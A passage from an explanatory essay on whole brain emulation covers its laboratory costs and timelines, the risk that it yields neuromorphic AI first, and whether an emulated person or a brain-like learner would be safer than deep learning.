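$$T = T_{\text{lab}} + \frac{T_{\text{digital}}}{a}$$

Suppose a 20-year project consists of ten years in the laboratory and ten years of analysis. Even if the analysis took no time, the project would still take ten years. AI could help scientists choose better experiments and so run fewer, but it could not make cells grow faster.

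The rules of plasticity may need the most laboratory work. Scientists could measure them by growing human neurons from stem cells, stimulating the cells, and then preserving them to see which molecules had changed. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and each measurement destroys the cell. A million measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary, because nobody has worked out the full rules for even one of the brain's 100 to 1,000 types of neuron.

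Scientists could simulate the molecules instead, but with current methods one virtual measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 in the laboratory. The best hope for a large speedup is that more capable AI will find much cheaper ways to run such simulations.

A team would also want to scan and test at least one mouse before it scanned a person. Scanning destroys the brain, so the team could not go back to record an important protein it had missed. For these reasons, the essay predicts that emulation will follow human-level AI by several years rather than several months. Schons is also sceptical, because the work has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and a gain in one does not carry over to the rest. In any case, a speedup that depends on human-level AI cannot make emulation arrive first.

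### Neuromorphic AI as a by-product

Some people would welcome an emulated person but oppose the research because they expect it to produce neuromorphic AI first. In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI a bad route because programmers who borrow parts of the brain could succeed with less understanding of what they are building, whereas working out AI mathematically from first principles is more likely to force them to understand it. He would like the builders of human-level AI to be able to prove theorems about how it will behave as it becomes more capable.

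Bostrom expects emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produces even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to his 2014 book, points out that such AI might be very unlike a human if it uses only a few key insights about the brain.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* (2026) develops this argument in detail. An emulation has to reproduce many kinds of cells and processes, some fast and electrical, others slow and chemical. Researchers will master the easy ones first. Long before they can copy a person, they will have partial emulations, such as a model that accurately predicts how a single neuron changes over a long period. AI companies could use whatever makes their own systems more capable and ignore the rest. The essay argues that research is harmful if it solves between 5% and 95% of the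 problem, and that most projects that make progress will end up in that range.

The essay also considers several ways to avoid the danger. A secret project would probably leak, or would be too isolated to solve such a hard problem. A team could copy only the fast electrical activity and leave out learning, but the copy might then behave like its donor for only about 30 seconds. A team could also use machine learning to fill in whatever it could not measure, but that might make the copy more capable without making it more human. The fly vision model described earlier shows how this could happen, since training produced 50 versions that did the same task about equally well with different parameters. In a model of the human cortex, such differences might affect how the model reasons or what goals it has.

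Others expect much less spillover. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Sandberg discussed the question and concluded that emulation research may not help AI very much. One reason is that an emulation need not depend on a better understanding of the brain's algorithms. The essay on the AI transition puts a number on the effect of investing $100 million in emulation. It multiplies neuroscience's 3% share of AI progress by the project's share of relevant neuroscience, about 7% of a year's spending:

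$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8\ \text{days}$$

The time the investment saves is proportional to how far away human-level AI is. If human-level AI is ten years away, the investment brings it forward by about a week.

This is a sensible estimate for a small project, but it doesn't address the worry about a large project that almost succeeds. The case against emulation research accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to how little of the brain anyone has emulated. It expresses less confidence that connectomics is harmful, and cites an argument by Byrnes that mapping the brain's wiring reduces the risk from AI. A wiring map alone does not contain a learning rule. The worry applies most clearly to companies like Flourish, which are deliberately looking for the brain's learning method.

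### Whether a copied person would be safer

Supporters of emulation reply that a faithful copy of a person would have human motives, which people understand better than those of a new kind of mind. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presents joint work with Carl Shulman arguing that emulations might help people build safe AI, though the two do not think a world of emulations would be stable. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, held a workshop on whether faster progress in emulation could reduce the danger from AI.

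Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) thought emulation would be safer if it came early, because slow computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought open research and open-source software would make it safer if owners can protect the machines that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if intruders can always get in. They tentatively favoured openness. A gradual start looks less realistic now, because computers will probably already be fast when the first good scan and cell models arrive.

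The argument from human motives depends on a very accurate copy. The essay on the AI transition points out that antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all change how people feel, learn or think. Slightly wrong plasticity rules might do the same to an emulation. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so nobody could judge its character by knowing the donor.

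Even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent. It would be in a position no human has been in, perhaps with great power and the ability to alter its own mind. Its owners could also make many altered copies and keep the most intelligent ones, and this selection might gradually change what the copies want. Schons started working on emulation partly because he hoped it would make AI safer, and he is now less certain that it would.

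A brain-like learner lacks this advantage. Its motives would depend on the drives its builders gave it and on what it learned, and nobody yet knows which drives produce a kind person.

### Whether partial understanding still counts against the brain route

Bostrom compared neuromorphic AI with a mathematical approach that its builders would understand. Deep learning is the leading approach in 2026, and its engineers do not fully understand the networks they train either. Their partial understanding is therefore a weak reason to prefer deep learning to a brain-like learner, and by Bostrom's standard both are undesirable.

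Researchers have spent years learning to examine and correct deep networks, and some of their tools might not work on a network of spiking neurons. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, whereas a brain-like learner might have much less to learn from. If a system never stops learning, as Flourish intends, safety tests before its release may be a poor guide to how it will behave a year later. Developers of mainstream AI could face the same problem if they built systems that learn continuously.

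If the brain uses a learning method that engineers lack, a company could add it to systems that are already very capable, and safety researchers might have little time to study the result. This concern applies however well anyone understands deep learning. It would matter less if deep learning reached human level without help from the brain. If deep learning stalled, discovering the method could restart progress, so the risk from brain research would be greatest when AI companies had the most reason to fund it.
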